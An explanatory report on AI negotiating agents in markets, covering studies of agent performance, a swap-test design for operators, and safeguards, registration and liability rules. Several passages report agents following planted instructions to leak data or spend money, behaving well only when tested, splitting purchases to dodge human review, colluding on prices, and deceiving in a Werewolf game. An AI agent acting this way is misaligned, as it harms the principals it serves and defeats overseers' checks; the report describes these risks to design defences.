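A supply contract is harder to negotiate well than the price of a phone, because the two sides must also agree on a quantity. In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller who makes goods for $30 each negotiates with a shop that sells them for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand is likely to be high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers of capability, conducted 9,840 of these negotiations.

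In the main experiment, each model bargained against itself. In the weakest tier, 19.2% of deals lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. All the agents had instructions to refuse such deals. One shop's agent offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for about $2,161, saying that this left a small profit. A seller's agent offered 45 units for $900 and claimed that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

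Two models that don't reason step by step before answering caused nearly all of these losses. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but can reason. The two were also the oldest models in the study, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. The mistakes were mostly arithmetic, and an ordinary program could have caught them before the agent signed.

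Weaker agents can also be easier to fool. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) covers 6,156 Christmas shopping runs across nine models. The models fell for an obviously fake offer in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did.

### What changes when one side upgrades

Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles. The average profits per deal show what each side gains or loses by changing its model.

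| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |

Changing one agent at a time measures the value of an upgrade more clearly than the gap between $931 and $680 that Liang and Xu emphasise, because both agents change between those two rows. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a seller loses $247 per deal by using the weaker model. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a buyer loses $45 by using the weaker model, but the seller gains only about $5 because the two agents settle on a contract with a lower combined profit.

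Each side does better with GPT-5.2, whatever the other side uses. If both upgrade for that reason, they move from the bottom row of the table to the top one. The seller gains $149 and the buyer loses $48, not counting the price of the better model. The buyer would be better off if neither side upgraded, but once the seller has, the buyer loses more by keeping the weaker model.

This ranking holds among models from one company but not across companies. When the top models from the three providers bargained with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, although it was in the top tier and almost never agreed to a losing contract. A general ranking of models is therefore a poor guide to which one will get a user the best price.

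Instructions mattered far more here than in Project Deal. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which measures its patience, and told both agents both numbers. When GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini, buyers took about 67% of the surplus if they were the patient side and about 26% if the seller was. Some buyers could gain from a false number. GPT-5-mini earned its principal about $234 more when its instructions understated the principal's patience. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so that figure is probably too high, but it suggests that changing one number in the instructions can be worth as much as a better model.

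Other research also suggests that instructions matter a lot. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu describe the entrants' prompting strategies as a main cause of the results. Asking an agent to be aggressive, as some of Anthropic's volunteers did, may just be a poor way to instruct it.

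### Evidence that points the other way

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded that better models do not negotiate better. They had four OpenAI models bargain over a house, with a seller who would accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer who would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the seller no gain over their minimum. None of the four consistently used a stronger position to get a better price.

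All four models were small and cheap, so the study provides little evidence about the most capable ones. Each model also bargained only with a copy of itself, and a model that is equally bad in both roles harms neither side on average. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a weak agent meets a strong one.

Stronger models have done better in more recent tests. *PieArena* (2026) had leading models negotiate with one another, compared them with 167 negotiations between people at an elite business school, and reported that the best agents had reached the level of MBA students. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of agent explained two to eight times as much of the variation in results as the type of counterparty. Some agents closed deals quickly on poor terms. Doubao 2.0 Pro took about two rounds and captured 55% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four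 and captured at least 75%.

Even newer models can fail to benefit from knowing more than the other side. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that the side that knew more about the car got the smaller share of the surplus. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its agents could correctly state what the other side wanted but didn't use that knowledge when making offers, and the better-informed side often gave up more for less in return.

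On 5 December, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### A swap test for market operators

An operator can use the design of Project Deal to regularly check the agents in its market, repeating the same tasks with different agents and comparing the results.

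1. Collect real tasks, such as 200 purchases, with the instructions and spending limits that users gave.
2. Run each task twice in a simulated copy of the market, once with each of the two agents under comparison. Keep the item, the instructions and the other side's agent the same.
3. Assign at random which agent goes first and which result, if any, becomes a real deal.
4. Record the price, any broken limits, the time taken and the cost of running the agent. Count a failed negotiation as a gain of zero and a loss-making deal as a negative gain.
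5. Subtract one agent's gain from the other's for each task, then average the differences.

Failed negotiations need to count because an agent can raise its average gain per deal by closing only the easy ones. Suppose one agent closes 90 of 100 deals with an average gain of €20, and another closes 60 with an average gain of €25. The second agent gets better prices but earns €1,500 in total, €300 less than the first. Similarly, in simulations by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but lost so many sales that its total profit was lower than that of several other models.

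Comparing within each task makes the test far more precise, because the price of a bicycle and the price of a book differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. Suppose the average difference is €3 and the individual differences have a standard deviation of €15. With 200 tasks, the standard error is

15/√200 ≈ €1.06

and the 95% range runs from about €0.90 to €5.10. If the operator instead gave each agent its own set of 200 unrelated tasks, and prices varied with a standard deviation of €40, the standard error would be

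40 × √(2/200) = €4

and the range would run from about −€4.80 to €10.80. The same €3 gap would then prove nothing.

Tasks from the same user are somewhat alike because they reflect that user's instructions and tastes. If the 200 tasks came from only 20 people, and the differences measured on the same person's tasks had a correlation of 0.1, the 200 tasks would provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The range would widen to roughly €0.10 to €5.90. An operator should therefore recruit more users before adding more tasks per user.

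Running each task several times also helps, because the same model can reach different deals from the same instructions. Results vary widely from deal to deal. In the study by Liang and Xu, the shop's demand, who made the first offer, patience and model tier together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share.

The same design can test a single behaviour. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) kept the scenario and the other side's program fixed and added one sentence in which the agent disclosed its user's private information. In negotiations that still ended in a deal, that sentence lowered the user's gain by about 0.3 on a normalised scale. The paper also tested extra instructions meant to protect users. They reduced one small model's breaches by 7 percentage points, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Larger models in the two families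 tested were not significantly better at avoiding such breaches, so an operator can't assume that an agent that gets good prices also keeps secrets.

A live test needs more care because somebody pays the worse price. Project Deal avoided this by carrying out only the deals made in an all-Opus market and using the mixed markets just for measurement. An operator that wants real transactions in a mixed market could refund the difference between the weaker agent's price and the stronger agent's.

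### What a swap test cannot show

In real markets, people choose their own agents. Someone who pays for the best model may also write clearer instructions or have better alternatives, which would affect the prices she gets. A randomised test removes these differences to isolate the model's effect, so the price gap between actual users could be larger or smaller than the gap measured in the test.

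The other side may also adapt. A seller that meets thousands of buyers can learn which agents give in early and open with higher prices when it recognises them. A short test against a seller whose strategy is fixed would therefore understate the cost of a weak agent. On the other hand, simulations usually leave out protections that real users have. Liang and Xu gave neither side anyone else to deal with, and they left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies put around purchasing agents.

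Testing one user at a time also can't show what would happen if everyone upgraded. If a buyer's better agent finds the only cheap bicycle, that buyer gains at the expense of whoever would otherwise have bought it. To measure the effect on the whole market, the operator has to run copies of it with different shares of strong agents, such as none, half and all. Project Deal had two all-Opus markets and two mixed ones, which is too few for a firm answer.

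Any result also has a short life. When a provider updates its model, the operator has to run the test again.

### Knowing the other side's model

A buyer who knew that the seller had a much stronger agent could ask for a fixed price, get other quotes or pay for a better agent of her own. But a seller could use the same information to identify buyers who are easy targets. Neither Anthropic in Project Deal, nor Zhu and colleagues, nor Liang and Xu varied whether an agent knew which model it was facing, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

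The closest evidence comes from games run by Kundu and colleagues, in which even a meaningless similarity score could change a model's choice. A label naming the other side's model could also change a bargain, even if the label is false.

An operator could find out by adding labels to the swap test. In one set of runs, neither agent would know the other's model. In a second, each would see the correct name, and in a third, each would see a false one. The false names would separate the effect of believing the other side is strong from the effect of its actual strength. The operator could also show the label to the users instead of the agents, since a person may walk away when her agent would not.

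### Do the gaps compound?

Tomašev and colleagues list greater inequality among the main risks of an economy of agents, and Anthropic raises the same concern at the end of Project Deal. Both worry that people with better agents will earn more and spend the extra money on still better agents.

The first step of this argument is sound, because a better agent is worth more to someone who trades more. Suppose it saves 2% on every purchase, about what the weakest buyers lost in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, and costs an extra €200 a year. It pays for itself only when

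0.02 × yearly spending > €200

or in other words above €10,000 a year. A household that spends €3,000 through its agent would save €60 and has no reason to upgrade. A company that spends €5 million would save €100,000. Large traders will therefore tend to have the better agents even if everyone chooses sensibly and pays the same price for them.

Whether the gap then compounds depends on what people do with the money. The household's loss adds up at a steady €60 a year. But if a reseller puts all its money into new stock every month, and its agent earns 2% more on each round than a rival's, it will be 27% ahead after a year (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27) and twice the rival's size after about three. Compounding is therefore a bigger danger among businesses that trade with their own capital than among consumers.

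Once a trader has the best model on sale, spending more brings no further advantage unless it buys something rivals can't get, such as a private model or records of many past deals. A bargainer also can't take more than the whole surplus, which may be small in a market with many sellers.

Cheap models are improving too. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) describes a test in which an inexpensive Qwen model, run in a loop where one copy manages others, scored 93.0 on a set of hard programming problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4 at more than ten times the cost, but it had only one attempt at each problem and would probably have gained from the same loop. Also, an agent can run a program to see whether it works, but after agreeing on a price it has no comparable way to check whether it could have done better.

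As cheap models improve, outright blunders will probably disappear first. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-5-mini made no loss-making deals when it bargained with itself, but as a seller it still earned $247 less per deal than GPT-5.2 did against the same strong buyer. Avoiding a bad contract takes a fixed level of skill, which cheap models can reach. How the surplus is divided depends on the two agents' relative skill, so a cheap model that improves can still lose as much as before if expensive models improve just as quickly.

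None of these experiments ran long enough to settle the question. In Project Deal, everyone started with the same $100, traded for a week and could not spend their earnings on a better agent. A direct test would let simulated traders keep their profits over many rounds and choose which model to pay for. It would then compare the final gaps in wealth between traders with the gaps that emerge when they all use the same model.

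## Choosing rules and safeguards for a market of agents

An operator that wrote a separate rule for every problem in an agent market would soon have a market that only large companies could afford to join. Four steps can keep the list short:

1. Name the harm, who suffers it and roughly how large it is. "Agents are opaque" is too vague to act on. "Camera buyers pay about €10 too much because one owner runs the two cheapest shops" is specific enough to test.
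2. Find who has the authority to act, and check that they also have a reason to.
3. Pick the least costly tool that reaches the harm, counting what it costs participants as well as the operator.
4. Decide in advance what would show that the tool has failed, and what to do then.

The party with the authority to enforce a rule often lacks the motive to do so. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents collude on prices, the companies that deployed them usually benefit at customers' expense. Deployers therefore have little reason to look for collusion unless the market's operator makes them. The operator may not want to either, because if it takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when prices are high. A competition regulator may be the only party with both the power and the motive to act.

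The effort a tool requires includes setting up whatever it depends on. For example, a limit of two concert tickets per customer works only if the operator can tell which agents belong to the same owner. Otherwise, an owner with ten agents can buy twenty tickets.

### Applying the steps

**A company's own agents.** In the server purchase, the harm was that the agent made a deal above its corrected spending limit. The company runs both the agent and the access system, so it can fix the fault without anyone else's permission. An automatic check of the current limit costs almost nothing, so the company could use one instead of having a person approve every purchase. It could test the check every month by lowering an agent's limit halfway through a mock negotiation. If the agent still makes a deal above the new limit, the company would suspend its agents' power to buy until it knows why.

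In a shared marketplace, the harm might be a seller that poses as its own competitor. The operator can act through its terms of participation, and its cheapest option is probably to have each seller name its owner in confidence, check the name against the bank account that receives the seller's payments, and show buyers which shops are linked. To test these checks, it could ask contractors to open ten pairs of shops, each pair secretly sharing an owner. If the checks miss more than two or three pairs, the operator also needs to examine the sellers' behaviour.

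Preventing some harms in a marketplace requires a rule that binds everyone. If agents share a stock-checking service that can handle only so many requests, a company that restrains its own agents just leaves more capacity for its rivals. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, such as a fishery, even though a sustainable strategy was available. They suggest quotas or a price for each use.

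On the open internet, a company has authority only over its own agent. It can build a narrow agent that can't do much damage, or send out a more capable one that deals mainly with agents following the same voluntary standards.

One risk to plan for is that an agent follows a planted instruction to leak data or spend money. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours. The agent's own judgement is a weak defence. In a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play it.

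Fixed limits are more reliable. A company could cap each purchase from an unknown seller at €50 and all such purchases at €500 a day. Without the daily cap, an attacker with a hundred fake shops could take €5,000. Testers can pose as sellers and try to push the agent past either limit. If they ever succeed, the limits don't work. The company should also count the genuine deals its agent turns down, because a limit that blocks most real business may cost more than the fraud.

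### The tools compared

| Tool | Harm it addresses | Who bears the cost | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration | Fraud by owners nobody can trace | Deployers, especially small ones | Register a shell company, or let the agent use a person's login |
| Disclosure of owner | False competition, fake reviews | Owners, who reveal their business links | Put a friend or subsidiary on the form |
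| Disclosure of model | Many agents failing at once | Deployers, who reveal a supplier | Name one model and run another |
| Minimum standards | Blunders by incompetent agents | Developers and deployers, who pay for tests | Submit one version and run another |
| Human approval | Large mistaken or unauthorised deals | Principals, in time and lost deals | Split a large deal into small ones |
| Cooling-off period | Deals a principal regrets | Sellers, who hold stock for buyers who may cancel | Deliver at once, before anyone can cancel |
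| Transaction delay | Sudden mass movements | Anyone who needs a quick deal | Trade on another platform |
| Automatic halt | A fault or price swing already under way | Honest traders caught in the halt | Stay just below the trigger |

Disclosure can be partial. A camera buyer needs to know that two shops share an owner, but she doesn't need the owner's name. Only the market's operator should probably see which model each agent runs on, because nobody has tested whether bargainers will exploit the other side if they know its agent is weaker. The operator can use this information to spot risks. If 70% of the market's buying agents run on one model, a single bad update could disrupt most of the demand.

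Minimum standards could be as broad as a professional licence. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need special training and testing before deployment, and that some agents may have to stay on approved platforms. They leave open whether public bodies or private firms should run the scheme. A marketplace can start with a much narrower safeguard, such as a program that rejects any contract priced below the seller's stated cost. The program would keep working after a model update, whereas a licence might need renewing.

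An agent may also behave well only during the test. Reid and colleagues describe checking for this by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only what it is told about its situation, for example that it is being evaluated or that nobody is monitoring it. If its behaviour changes, passing the test is poor evidence of how it will trade.

### How many deals people can review

A hypothetical market handles 10,000 deals a day, and the largest 2% account for 40% of the value. Each review takes five minutes.

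All deals: 10,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 833 hours

Largest 2%: 200 × 5 minutes ≈ 17 hours

Two people could review the 200 largest deals each day with a little overtime, while reviewing the other 9,800 would take more than a hundred people. Suppose reviewers cost €40 an hour and the average deal is worth €100. Reviewing the 200 largest deals then costs €667 a day and covers purchases worth €400,000, so it pays for itself if it prevents losses of about 0.17% of that value. Reviewing the rest would cost €32,667 a day and cover €600,000, so it would have to prevent losses of more than 5.4%. Losses that high are plausible only if something has gone badly wrong.

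But the largest deals don't necessarily cause the most harm. If one deal in a hundred is wrong, whatever its size, reviewers who check only the largest 2% will see about two of the day's hundred wrong deals. A fault in a popular shopping agent could overcharge thousands of people by €3 each without any of those deals reaching a reviewer. Checking a random sample of the small deals helps. A sample of 98 takes about eight more hours to check and has a 99% chance of including at least one bad deal if the fault affects 5% of them. If it affects 1%, the chance falls to 63%.

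A fixed threshold also gives agents a reason to split purchases. If reviews start at €1,000, an agent can avoid them by buying €3,000 of supplies in four orders of €750. It may do this without being told to evade the rule, because small orders go through faster. The operator should apply the threshold to each principal's total purchases for the day.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, compares this with an attack on login systems in which a thief sends approval requests to someone's phone until she taps "allow". An agent that asks too often can train its user to approve everything. The post mentions one alternative, in which the user approves a plan in advance and the agent needs to ask again only if it departs from the plan.

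Clearer paperwork makes each review shorter. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before they commit. If this cut a review from five minutes to two, the same 17 hours would cover the largest 500 deals instead of 200. An operator can check whether its reviewers are still reading by inserting a few deals with obvious errors and counting how many they approve.

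### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period lets a principal cancel after the agents have agreed, so nobody has to read every deal beforehand. Consumers in the EU and Britain have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, though not hotel bookings for specific dates. Businesses generally have no such right unless a contract grants it, so the company that bought the servers would have needed a marketplace rule allowing it to cancel.

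Sellers bear the cost of cancellations, and agents could make it much larger. A buying agent can agree to buy a camera for €80, keep searching, and cancel if it finds one for €70. A person might not bother, but an agent can do this for every purchase. Sellers would then hold stock for deals that mostly fall through. A small cancellation fee would discourage this. With a €3 fee, cancelling to save €2 would lose money, but someone whose agent bought the wrong €700 fridge would still pay to cancel.

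Cancellation doesn't help when an agent has sent out information, such as a customer list, so that check has to come before the exchange.

### When every agent switches insurer

Delays and halts address a different kind of harm, in which each deal is reasonable but thousands of them together disrupt the market. Shopping agents can cause this harm by all seeking the cheapest insurance policy, as a small invented market shows.

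Two insurers, A and B, each have 5,000 customers and charge €500 a year. Each raises its price by €10 for every 1,000 customers above 5,000 and lowers it by €10 for every 1,000 below. Every customer has an agent that looks for the lower price. When A briefly offers a small discount, all of B's customers move to A. With 10,000 customers, A now charges €550, while B, with none, charges €450. Everyone moves to B, and the prices swap. This can continue indefinitely, with a €100 price gap and 10,000 switches in every round, although the cost of providing insurance has not changed.

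Now suppose the platform lets only a randomly chosen tenth of the more expensive insurer's customers switch each day. On the first day 500 people move, which makes A's price €505 and B's €495. The insurers still take turns as the cheaper one, but the price gap never exceeds €10 and eventually settles at about €5.

Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give providers, regulators and other agents time to respond. But if every agent has to wait exactly 24 hours, B's customers will all arrive at A together a day later. The delay helps more if its length varies at random, or if each agent must check the price again before the switch takes effect. With a second price check, A can see 5,000 requests coming and announce its new price, and many agents will withdraw.

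Waiting costs little in this market, since a customer who stands to save €50 a year loses about 14 cents for each day of delay. Someone who needs insurance to drive home tonight loses far more, so the platform should exempt people who have no cover. In a market for last-minute hotel rooms, even an hour's delay could spoil the deal.

An automatic halt stops trading only when something looks wrong, so most customers never notice it. The platform might pause switching if more than 5% of an insurer's customers ask to leave within an hour. In the example, this would stop the rush after 250 requests instead of 5,000. If the platform then simply reopened switching, the other 4,750 requests would go through at once, so it would need to release them in batches, at updated prices.

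A halt can also make a rush worse. If agents know that switching stops after 250 requests, each has a reason to be among the first 250. Keeping the trigger secret reduces this problem. A halt on one platform may send agents to another, which is why Reid and colleagues suggest measuring switching across marketplaces. This would require competing platforms to share their figures or a regulator to collect them.

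The operator could judge whether these measures work by counting the customers who switch back within a month. If that number stays high, agents are still reacting to one another's moves. If hardly anyone switches at all, the delay may be protecting insurers from competition.

### The case for registering agents

Hadfield and Koh begin with the history of human identity. The Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames to tax people. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there, which makes others willing to sign contracts with them. Agents have no equivalent legal identity, and Hadfield and Koh argue that they will need one.

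One possibility is to require an identified person or organisation to register as the owner of each agent that enters a contract, and to be legally accountable for everything the agent does. A seller that lost money would then know whom to sue, and the owner would have a reason to supervise the agent.

It is difficult to hold someone responsible for everything an AI agent does because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Even product liability, which can apply without negligence, has exceptions for unforeseeable events. When a human agent acts for someone, the principal is normally bound only by acts within the authority she gave, or appeared to give. The limits of that authority are hard to define when an AI agent is told to "go make $1 million". Registration would therefore show whom to sue, but it would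 not guarantee that the claim succeeds unless liability law also changes.

Another option is to treat agents as legal persons, as the law treats companies. An agent would hold assets in its own name, and a court could seize them. But an owner could give an agent €100 and send it out to make promises worth €10,000. The law would therefore have to require a minimum balance or insurance, and somebody would have to check that each agent had it.

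Whoever runs a register must also decide how long to keep a bad record. Permanent blacklisting is harsh if an agent broke a contract by accident. Hadfield and Koh note that erasing old records might also stop customers from crowding towards a few agents with long, favourable histories, giving newcomers a chance.

One serious objection to compulsory registration is that whoever controls the register decides who may trade, and a platform that runs one could use it against competitors. Amazon already blocks outside agents without a register. An operator could reduce this danger by accepting several independent registrars and letting rejected applicants appeal, but a dishonest owner would then have more registrars to try.

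Registration would cost small deployers the most relative to their size. A yearly cost of €500, including paperwork, would be 2.5% of sales for a craft seller whose agent brings in €20,000, and 0.001% for a company with sales of €50 million. A free basic tier for low-value trade would help, although fraudsters could then open many small accounts. Letting one registration cover all of an owner's agents would avoid that problem and save most of the paperwork.

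Unregistered agents might also avoid the rule by moving to a platform without it or by using an ordinary user account. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own login details, which makes an agent hard to distinguish from its user. A strict rule could encourage people to do this. NIST's post notes broad recognition that the secure option will also have to be the easy one.

Incentives to register are a partial answer. A marketplace could offer registered agents faster payment, higher spending limits and use of its dispute process, while leaving small purchases open to all agents. Compulsory registration seems easier to justify for agents that handle other people's money or make large commitments, because an untraceable owner can do the most damage in those cases.

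### When nobody can find the responsible agent

Registration also doesn't settle who pays when nobody can trace a mistake through a chain of agents. For example, a café owner might use an online ordering service. The service's agent passes her order to a second company's sourcing agent, which leaves the paperwork to a third company's agent. She receives €9,000 worth of coffee she didn't want, and the surviving records don't show where the order went wrong.

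The supplier may be entitled to its money if it reasonably believed that the order was authorised. The café owner would then have to recover the loss from one of the three companies, and she would normally bear it herself if she couldn't prove which one caused it.

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan explains why existing law is a poor fit. Rules on defective components are designed for products whose parts a manufacturer chose in advance, but AI agents may choose one another during the job. Employment and agency law is designed for actions that someone authorised. Courts can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed. California's AB 316 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, but it doesn't settle which of several companies should pay.

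**The deployer pays.** The ordering service could compensate the café owner and then try to recover the money from the other two. This is simple for her and gives the service a reason to choose its partners carefully, but a few such claims might bankrupt a small service. Srinivasan suggests a related rule, under which the developer of the agent that coordinated the job is presumed responsible unless it can show otherwise.

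**The platform pays.** If all three agents met on one platform, the platform could spread the loss across its fees. One €9,000 claim per 100,000 deals would add nine cents to the fee for each deal. The platform could also require better records. However, it would have a reason to exclude unfamiliar agents, and deployers might take less care if someone else paid for their mistakes. On the open internet, there may be no platform to pay.

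**The three companies share the loss.** If each pays €3,000, none faces ruin. But a company that could have prevented the mistake for €4,000 may not bother, because that would save it only €3,000. If one of the three has disappeared, the café owner gets only €6,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full €9,000 from any one of them, and that company would have to pursue the others for their shares. This protects her better, but a careful company may end up paying the share of a careless one that has no money.

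A marketplace could combine these options in its terms of service. A company that couldn't produce a record of its step would bear the loss. If all the records existed and the cause was still unclear, the ordering service would pay, or a fund financed by fees would pay if the service was insolvent. This would give every company a reason to keep records, which none of the three options does reliably alone. But a company could also avoid the loss by producing a convincing false record, so the operator would still need to cross-check the records.

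### Where official action stands

Most official work on agents in late 2026 consists of guidance, research and proposals.

| Measure | Status | New duty on a private agent market |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | None, but companies can't blame the AI's autonomy |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties taking effect in stages | Duties for companies that provide or deploy AI systems |
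| EU and British cancellation rights | Law, older than AI agents | None specific to agents |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Government guidance, launched January 2026 | None |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Security advice, published 2026 | None |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary standards work since February 2026 | None |
| Identity system for US intelligence agencies | Pilots planned for autumn 2026 | None |
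| Registration of business agents | Proposal | None |

The EU AI Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. Srinivasan objects that when an agent calls another company's tool during a job, responsibility spreads over several firms, none of which can see the whole chain. The Act also requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not help a seller whose visitor is an agent.

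Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance worked with the Australian Signals Directorate on *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Srinivasan describes Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. Reid and colleagues list both documents as guidance on single agents, so a market operator will find less in them about dealings between agents.

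In the United States, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims on 17 February: industry-led standards, community-maintained open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked for comments on how companies might identify agents in their own systems. The August post, which drew on the replies, found usable standards for agents inside companies but called consumer agents a greater challenge, because a business has little control over how they identify themselves. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series on 27 October.

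The American call for agent IDs concerns government computers. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a speech by Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, who said the government had no single identity system across its agencies. The article says agents need something like a digital birth certificate, which would be used to decide what each one may do. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the autumn. If the pilots succeed, they could show how to issue identities across many organisations. But intelligence agencies can exclude any agent they don't recognise, whereas a public market would lose customers if it did the same.

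Estonia's e-Residency programme gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity with which they can run an Estonian company online. In the opinion article *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Liina Vahtras (2026), who has headed the programme, considered what a framework for registering agents might look like. An agent registered through such a programme would at least have an identified person behind it, though a court in another country might still struggle to collect money from that person.
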